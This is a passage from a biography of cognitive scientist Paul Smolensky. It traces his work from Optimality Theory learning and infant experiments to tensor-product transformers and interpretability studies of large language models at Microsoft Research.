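Smolensky moved to the cognitive science department at Johns Hopkins University in the mid-1990s. He gave his affiliation as Boulder on the 1993 manuscript and Johns Hopkins on the 1997 article. Legendre moved to Johns Hopkins in 1995. Tesar, who had started working with Smolensky on how a child could find the right ranking, finished his doctorate at Boulder the same year.

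Ten constraints can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so a child could not try the rankings one at a time. In Tesar and Smolensky's solution, constraint demotion, the learner uses each mistake to move a constraint down. Suppose a learner has the ranking "no final consonant", "no insertion", "no deletion" and hears an adult say *tat*, where the learner's own grammar would produce *ta*. *Tat* violates "no final consonant", while *ta* violates "no deletion". The learner therefore moves "no final consonant" to just below "no deletion", and the grammar now produces *tat*.

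Tesar and Smolensky proved that this procedure reaches a correct ranking, if one exists, after at most n(n − 1) informative examples, where n is the number of constraints. For ten constraints, the limit is 90. The proof assumes that the learner knows how the adult has grouped sounds into syllables and larger units, which the learner cannot hear directly. They proposed that the learner use the current ranking to guess this grouping, correct the ranking to fit the guess, and repeat. This cycle did well in early simulations, but Tesar and Smolensky had no proof that it always succeeds.

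The starting order of the constraints matters too. If a child learning a language without final consonants starts with faithfulness constraints on top, every word it hears will fit the ranking, and it will never discover that *tat* is impossible. In 1996 Smolensky therefore proposed that children start with the structural constraints on top and demote them only when they hear words that break them.

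This starting order also suggested why young children understand words that they cannot yet say. When a child wants to say "bat", the structural constraints favor a simple pronunciation, such as *ta*. When the same child hears an adult say *bat*, the pronunciation is fixed and the child has only to identify the word. Every candidate word breaks the structural constraints equally, so faithfulness determines the choice, and the child correctly picks "bat". A single grammar accounts for both results, whereas earlier theories seemed to need one grammar for speaking and another for listening.

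Smolensky tested the idea with Peter Jusczyk, a Johns Hopkins psychologist who studied how infants perceive speech. They measured how long babies listened to made-up words that either obeyed or broke a structural constraint. Babies in their first year listened longer to the words that obeyed it, which was consistent with the proposed starting order. However, they had already heard months of English, so the preference might have come from experience rather than an inborn ranking.

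### *The Harmonic Mind* and a new graduate programme

Smolensky and Legendre applied OT to syntax. In 1993 they published an account of how languages mark the subject and object of a verb, the first OT work in print outside phonology. They later studied how languages form questions. Their two-volume book, *The Harmonic Mind* (2006), gathered two decades of research into what they called the Integrated Connectionist/Symbolic architecture. It covers tensor products, Harmonic Grammar, OT and the infant experiments, and continues the debate with Fodor. Smolensky also co-wrote *Learnability in Optimality Theory* (2000) with Tesar and edited a textbook on the mathematics of neural networks (1996) with Michael Mozer and Rumelhart.

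At Johns Hopkins he chaired the cognitive science department and built up its PhD programme. He also led "Unifying the Science of Language", a project within IGERT, the US National Science Foundation's scheme for training graduate students across disciplines. IGERT's *Developing the new area of "Processing Linguistics"* describes one of the project's aims, which was to study the mental processes of speaking and understanding with the methods linguists use to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The scheme's profile of Smolensky credits him with a professional seminar for all the trainees. The university also added courses on inference and on experiments in syntax and meaning.

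Several of his students became known for work that combines linguistics with psychology or computing. Academic Tree lists Tesar as his student at Boulder and several others at Johns Hopkins, including Matthew Goldrick (2003), Lisa Davidson (2004), John Hale (2004), Adam Buchwald (2006) and Gaja Jarosz (2007). Davidson studied how people pronounce sound sequences that their own language lacks. Hale proposed that the effort of reading a word depends on how unexpected it is in context, an idea that psychologists now test routinely. The Cognitive Science Society also names the phonologists Colin Wilson and Adamantios Gafos among Smolensky's students.

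### Honours

In 2005 Smolensky became the fifth recipient of the David E. Rumelhart Prize, an annual award of $100,000 for contributions to the theoretical foundations of human cognition. Robert Glushko, a former student of Rumelhart's, and Pamela Samuelson fund the prize. Glushko and McClelland announced the plan for it in 2000, after a degenerative brain disease had ended Rumelhart's career. *The Rumelhart Prize at 10* (Bechtel, Behrmann and colleagues, 2010), which Smolensky co-wrote, describes Rumelhart's belief that the field's progress depended on rigorous, formal theories of the mind.

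The Society honoured Smolensky for a research programme in which connectionist and symbolic theories describe the mind at two levels, and for the programme's results, above all OT. It called OT "the first formal theory of cross-linguistic typology", meaning a theory of how languages may differ. That is generous, because linguists in Chomsky's tradition had already tried to explain such differences as the settings of a few universal switches, or parameters. The claim that OT was the first major challenger to Chomsky and Halle's framework in phonology is easier to defend.

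Smolensky was twice president of the Cognitive Science Society and also served as president of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology. He held a Blaise Pascal Chair in Paris, which the French state and the Paris region award to foreign researchers. The biography published with his talk *Towards Understandable Neural Networks for High Level AI Tasks* dates the chair to 2008–9. Sharon Peperkamp's announcement, *conference Paul Smolensky* (2010), lists the chair's closing lecture at the École Normale Supérieure on 16 June 2010. The later date is not surprising, since holders may spread their twelve months over two years, according to EPWS's *International Research Chairs applications*.

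In 2015 he was Sapir Professor at the Linguistic Society of America's summer institute in Chicago. According to the Society's *Events* list, his public lecture on 7 July was titled "Grammar with Gradient Symbol Structures". By then he was developing grammars in which a symbol can be partly present. OT, which uses whole symbols and strictly ranked constraints, had not allowed for this.

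## Microsoft Research and modern AI, 2016 to 2026

### Symbols that are partly present

In 2014, Smolensky set out a framework called Gradient Symbolic Computation with his former student Matthew Goldrick, who became a linguist at Northwestern University, and Donald Mathis. Smolensky gave up the whole symbols of Optimality Theory for a system where a symbol can be partly active, two symbols can share one position, and one symbol can spread across two positions.

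French liaison shows why a linguist might want this. The final *t* of *petit* is silent in *petit chien* but pronounced in *petit ami* ("boyfriend"). The usual analysis in Optimality Theory stores a whole *t* at the end of *petit*, while other linguists have placed it at the start of the second word. In a 2016 paper, and a 2020 paper with Eric Rosen, Smolensky and Goldrick proposed that the *t* is in both places, at partial strength in each. In *petit ami*, the two partial *t*s add up to a sound strong enough to pronounce. *Chien* has no partial *t* to add, so the weak *t* of *petit* stays silent.

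The tensor product can already represent a symbol spread across two positions. Suppose *t* is the vector (2, 4), the end of the first word is (1, 0), and the start of the second is (0, 1). The vector halfway between the two positions is (0.5, 0.5). Binding *t* to it gives a grid with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and reading either position from that grid yields (1, 2), which is *t* at half strength. But a speaker must still say either *t* or nothing, so the network raises Harmony while moving towards states in which each position holds one whole symbol.

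In *Neurocompositional computing* (2022), Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues argued that partial symbols explain sound patterns that no single theory with whole symbols can cover, even a probabilistic one. But partial symbols also give the linguist more numbers to adjust, so a good fit is less surprising.

### The move to Microsoft

Smolensky presented the framework in three talks at Microsoft Research. The third was on Friday 16 October, which matches the 2015 calendar. He called the results so far "purely theoretical", but researchers at Microsoft were already exploring how to use them on large practical problems. The aim was to build networks that people could understand.

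The announcements of the talks gave Johns Hopkins as his only affiliation. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018), which he co-wrote, lists his affiliations as Microsoft first and Johns Hopkins second. He therefore took up the Microsoft post between late 2015 and 2018, but the exact year is uncertain. His collaborators at the company included Roland Fernandez and Jianfeng Gao. Microsoft Research's *Neurocompositional AI* lists Gao as a technical fellow and corporate vice president.

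### Building tensor products into a transformer

Much of this work involved adding tensor products to deep networks and then training the networks in the usual way. The best example is the TP-Transformer of 2019, which Smolensky, Fernandez and Gao built with Imanol Schlag, Nebojsa Jojic and Jürgen Schmidhuber.

The TP-Transformer modifies the transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. A transformer gives each word or character a vector and revises it over many layers. At each layer, a step called attention computes, for every position, a weighted sum of information from other positions. The weights control where the information comes from, but later layers do not receive them directly. In the TP-Transformer, each position also generates a role vector and binds it to the information it receives, so the relation between the positions becomes part of the vector that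 later layers use.

In Microsoft Research's *Next-generation architectures bridge gap between neural and symbolic representations with neural symbols* (2019), Smolensky described what the network had learned. Given 2/5 + 3/7, it encoded the 5 partly by finding the division sign that has 5 as its denominator, although it had not been explicitly taught about fractions.

According to the same post, the system had raised the record on a large set of mathematics problems, up to high-school level and beyond, from 76% to 84%. Longer training accounted for much of the gain. In figures that Smolensky (2019) showed at a workshop that December, the TP-Transformer scored 80.7% and an ordinary transformer 77.4% after the same amount of training. The TP-Transformer reached 84% only after about two and a half times as much training. On problems outside the range of the training examples, where a better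 representation of structure should have helped most, the TP-Transformer scored 52.5% and the ordinary transformer 52.0% at equal training.

The design did not become standard. Later language models kept the ordinary transformer, used far more data and computing power, and could solve much harder problems than those in such sets.

### Neurocompositional computing

In the 2022 paper, Smolensky, Thomas McCoy, Fernandez, Goldrick and Gao offered an explanation of why neural networks had advanced so far. They argued that human intelligence depends on both continuity and compositionality. Continuity means that information is encoded in numbers that can vary by tiny amounts. A neural network stores information as vectors of such numbers, so what it learns about "lock" carries over to "fasten", which has a similar vector. Compositionality means handling a complex thing through its parts, as when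 someone who knows "lock" and "-able" understands "lockable".

Symbolic programs of the twentieth century were compositional but not continuous, while most neural networks of the time were continuous but not compositional. Smolensky and his four coauthors called computation with both properties "neurocompositional" and attributed part of AI's recent progress to a limited form of it. Image-recognition networks combine analyses of small patches into analyses of larger ones, and transformers link words in patterns that partly match grammatical relations. Tensor products would take this further by giving the network an explicit vector for the structure itself.

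Smolensky and colleagues' simplest test was copying a sequence of five digits. They withheld from training every sequence in which a digit matched its own position, such as a 4 in fourth place. To copy such a sequence, a network must apply what it learned about a digit in other positions to one where that digit never appeared in training. They trained 100 networks of each of three types and counted how many learned to copy every possible sequence. None of the older recurrent networks did, compared with about a third of the transformers and more than two thirds of the transformers with tensor products.

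The experiment shows that built-in structure helps a small network learn a perfectly regular task. It cannot show how much of AI's progress came from structure and how much from scale, the paper's larger question. The five also conceded that tensor products had so far brought smaller gains than full compositional ability should bring. One reason was that their networks could not yet place one structure inside another, although the mathematics had allowed this since 1990.

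### A transformer built by hand

By then, large language models could pick up an arbitrary pattern from one example in the prompt, the text a user supplies, and apply it to new symbols. Critics of connectionism had thought neural networks could not do this. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) asked how any network could.

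Suppose the prompt shows that B V D E becomes D E V B, and then presents F G H V K L. The correct continuation is K L V F G H, because the parts on either side of V swap places. The letters mean nothing, so knowledge of English does not help.

The team wrote a program for such tasks and translated it into the weights of a slightly modified transformer. The program is a production system, a list of rules that each perform an action when a condition is met. Each layer carries out one rule. Attention tests the condition by finding a position whose stored values match, and the network then copies information from there.

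The first group of rules analyses the prompt. V appears in both the example and the new string, so these rules label it a fixed marker and the remaining letters the contents of slots. A second group fills the slots with the new letters, following the order of the example's answer. The network solved the first 1,000 problems in each of four test sets, including three kinds that networks trained on examples had done poorly on. The team also proved that, with suitable rules, a network of this type can perform any computation that a computer can.

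Smolensky and his co-authors stressed that they had shown what a transformer can compute, not what it learns. Ordinary transformers may solve the same problems differently. The program also had practical restrictions. For instance, a pattern with two pairs of brackets needed a different symbol for each pair.

### Looking for tensor products in trained networks

Smolensky returned to the problem of explaining what a network has learned about language, which he had raised in 1990. He worked on it with McCoy, then a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins and now at Yale, and Tal Linzen, now at New York University.

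In the 2018 study, McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to store up to six digits in a single vector and then reproduce them. They fitted a tensor product formula to the stored vectors, then replaced the part of the network that produced those vectors with the formula. Networks that read from left to right still gave the right output more than 99% of the time. None of the formulas the team tried fit the networks that read in both directions, but these networks had also learned the task less well.

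The team then examined four networks that other researchers had trained on English sentences. For most purposes, a formula that ignored word order matched them about as well as one that included it. The networks had apparently learned little about sentence structure, perhaps because their training tasks did not require it.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the method far more widely. Paul Soulos, another member of the Johns Hopkins group, had worked on editing the encodings, and Linzen and Smolensky completed the team. They began with ten recurrent networks that had learned to reverse lists of up to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. In each, an encoder turns the list into a vector and a decoder turns the vector into the answer. The test has four steps:

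1. The researchers choose the fillers and roles. Here the fillers are the letters, and a letter's role is its position counted from both ends of the list.
2. They fit the formula W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b to the encoder's vectors. The symbols f and r stand for the filler and role vectors and ⊗ for the tensor product, while W and b stretch, rotate and shift the sum to match the network's own coordinates.
3. They remove the encoder and give the decoder the formula's vectors, with no further training.
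4. They count how often the decoder still produces the entire correct list.

It did so at least 99.98% of the time in all ten networks. The team repeated the test with four types of network and three tasks: copying a list of letters, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. The average was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations and 97.3% in the other.

Two checks count against the idea that the formula fitted only because it was flexible enough to fit anything. The formula fitted worse with roles based on a letter's neighbours, as in the past-tense network of 1986, even though this gave it 729 roles instead of 21. When the networks learned to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which their original order does not matter, a formula without positions fitted well.

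### Seven language models

The next experiments used seven large language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. The team took each model's vector for the full stop at the end of a list or sentence and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from it. They then replaced the model's vectors with ones computed from the formula. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder reconstructed the words perfectly. For lists, it did about as well as it had with the model's own vectors.

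For more complicated sentences, the decoder reconstructed 96% exactly from the formula's vectors, compared with 71% from vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the model's vectors contain a noisy version of the structure that the formula expresses cleanly. Roles based on word order fitted the model's vectors better than roles based on grammar, so the vector at the full stop seems to encode mainly the position of each word.

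A separate decoder cannot show whether the language model itself uses the structure, so the team tested GPT-OSS's own output on six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the result of computer code, and making active sentences passive. They replaced the model's vectors for the problem at every layer and had it produce the answer. With the best set of roles, its accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

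They also edited the vectors by subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another. GPT-OSS normally outputs −14 for the problem −2 + 3 × −4. When they replaced the 3 with an 8 in the vectors, it output −34, although the text of the problem had not changed. Another edit moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average.

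The edits bear directly on Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that the parts of a tensor product have no effects of their own. When the researchers changed one part and left the others alone, the output usually changed as the symbolic description predicted.

The method has limits. The researchers supplied the roles, and for GPT-OSS the most accurate ones were specific to each task, such as "adjective modifying the object". A good fit shows that some formula of this type works, but the network may use a simpler set of roles or another way of multiplying fillers by roles. The fit also does not show how a network builds its encoding, since an ordinary transformer has no step that computes a tensor product. The researchers tested only tasks that a short symbolic program could solve perfectly, which favours a symbolic description.

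Neural networks often fail when a familiar word appears in an unfamiliar position, though a system that stores words and positions separately should handle this easily. McCoy and colleagues suggested that networks may develop orderly encodings only for the combinations that appear in their training data.

### Where this leaves symbols

McCoy, Soulos, Linzen and Smolensky took their results as support for Smolensky's 1988 view that networks approximate symbol systems without implementing them exactly. They cited the edits that failed and the noise in the full-stop vectors. The noise is the better evidence, since an edit might also fail if the researchers had chosen slightly wrong roles.

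*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to support the opposite view, although McCoy was one of its five authors. Psychologists had long argued that people must think in symbols because they combine ideas freely, produce endless new sentences and learn from few examples. Neural networks now show similar abilities, so Griffiths and colleagues concluded that these abilities are no longer good evidence that the mind's processes are symbolic. They still considered symbols useful for describing the problems a mind has to solve, and noted that networks acquire such abilities from data generated by symbolic systems, such as language and computer code.

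The two papers are compatible. Griffiths and colleagues left open the possibility that networks succeed by implementing symbols internally and called for research to find out, which the 2026 experiments begin to do. If a network contains approximate symbols, its success is weak evidence against symbols in the mind. Without a similar test on brain recordings, it is also weak evidence for them.

### Views on AI

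Smolensky has made most of his public remarks on AI in co-authored papers. In 2024, he and his colleagues wrote that transformers far outperform every symbolic model of language and produce complex English almost flawlessly. They also wrote that even the best networks cannot recombine what they know as robustly as humans can, and that the networks' failures suggest they understand the world in a fundamentally different way from humans. They suspected that transformers succeed because they combine continuity with compositionality.

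He has long presented intelligibility as a main reason for using tensor products. In his 2019 post for Microsoft Research, he predicted that engineers would be able to find out why a model makes a mistake and alter its activations to change its behaviour. The 2022 paper describes a network that answered questions about Wikipedia articles. The network sometimes encoded the "Who" in the name of the television character Dr. Who as a question word, and it was five times more likely to give a wrong answer when it did so.

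Smolensky and his co-authors wrote in 2022 that understanding AI's progress is critical for controlling its development and minimizing its hazards. The harm they discussed was socially toxic bias in the text that models generate, which they thought was hard to correct while the models remain opaque.

### Present posts

Microsoft lists Smolensky as a member of its Deep Learning Group and as the part-year Krieger-Eisenhower professor of cognitive science at Johns Hopkins. A Harvard University biography dated April 2025 also lists the Johns Hopkins chair, but other accounts call him professor emeritus. The August 2026 paper lists Microsoft as his only current affiliation and notes that he was also affiliated with Johns Hopkins when the project began. He may have retired from the university since the spring of 2025 while keeping his post at Microsoft.
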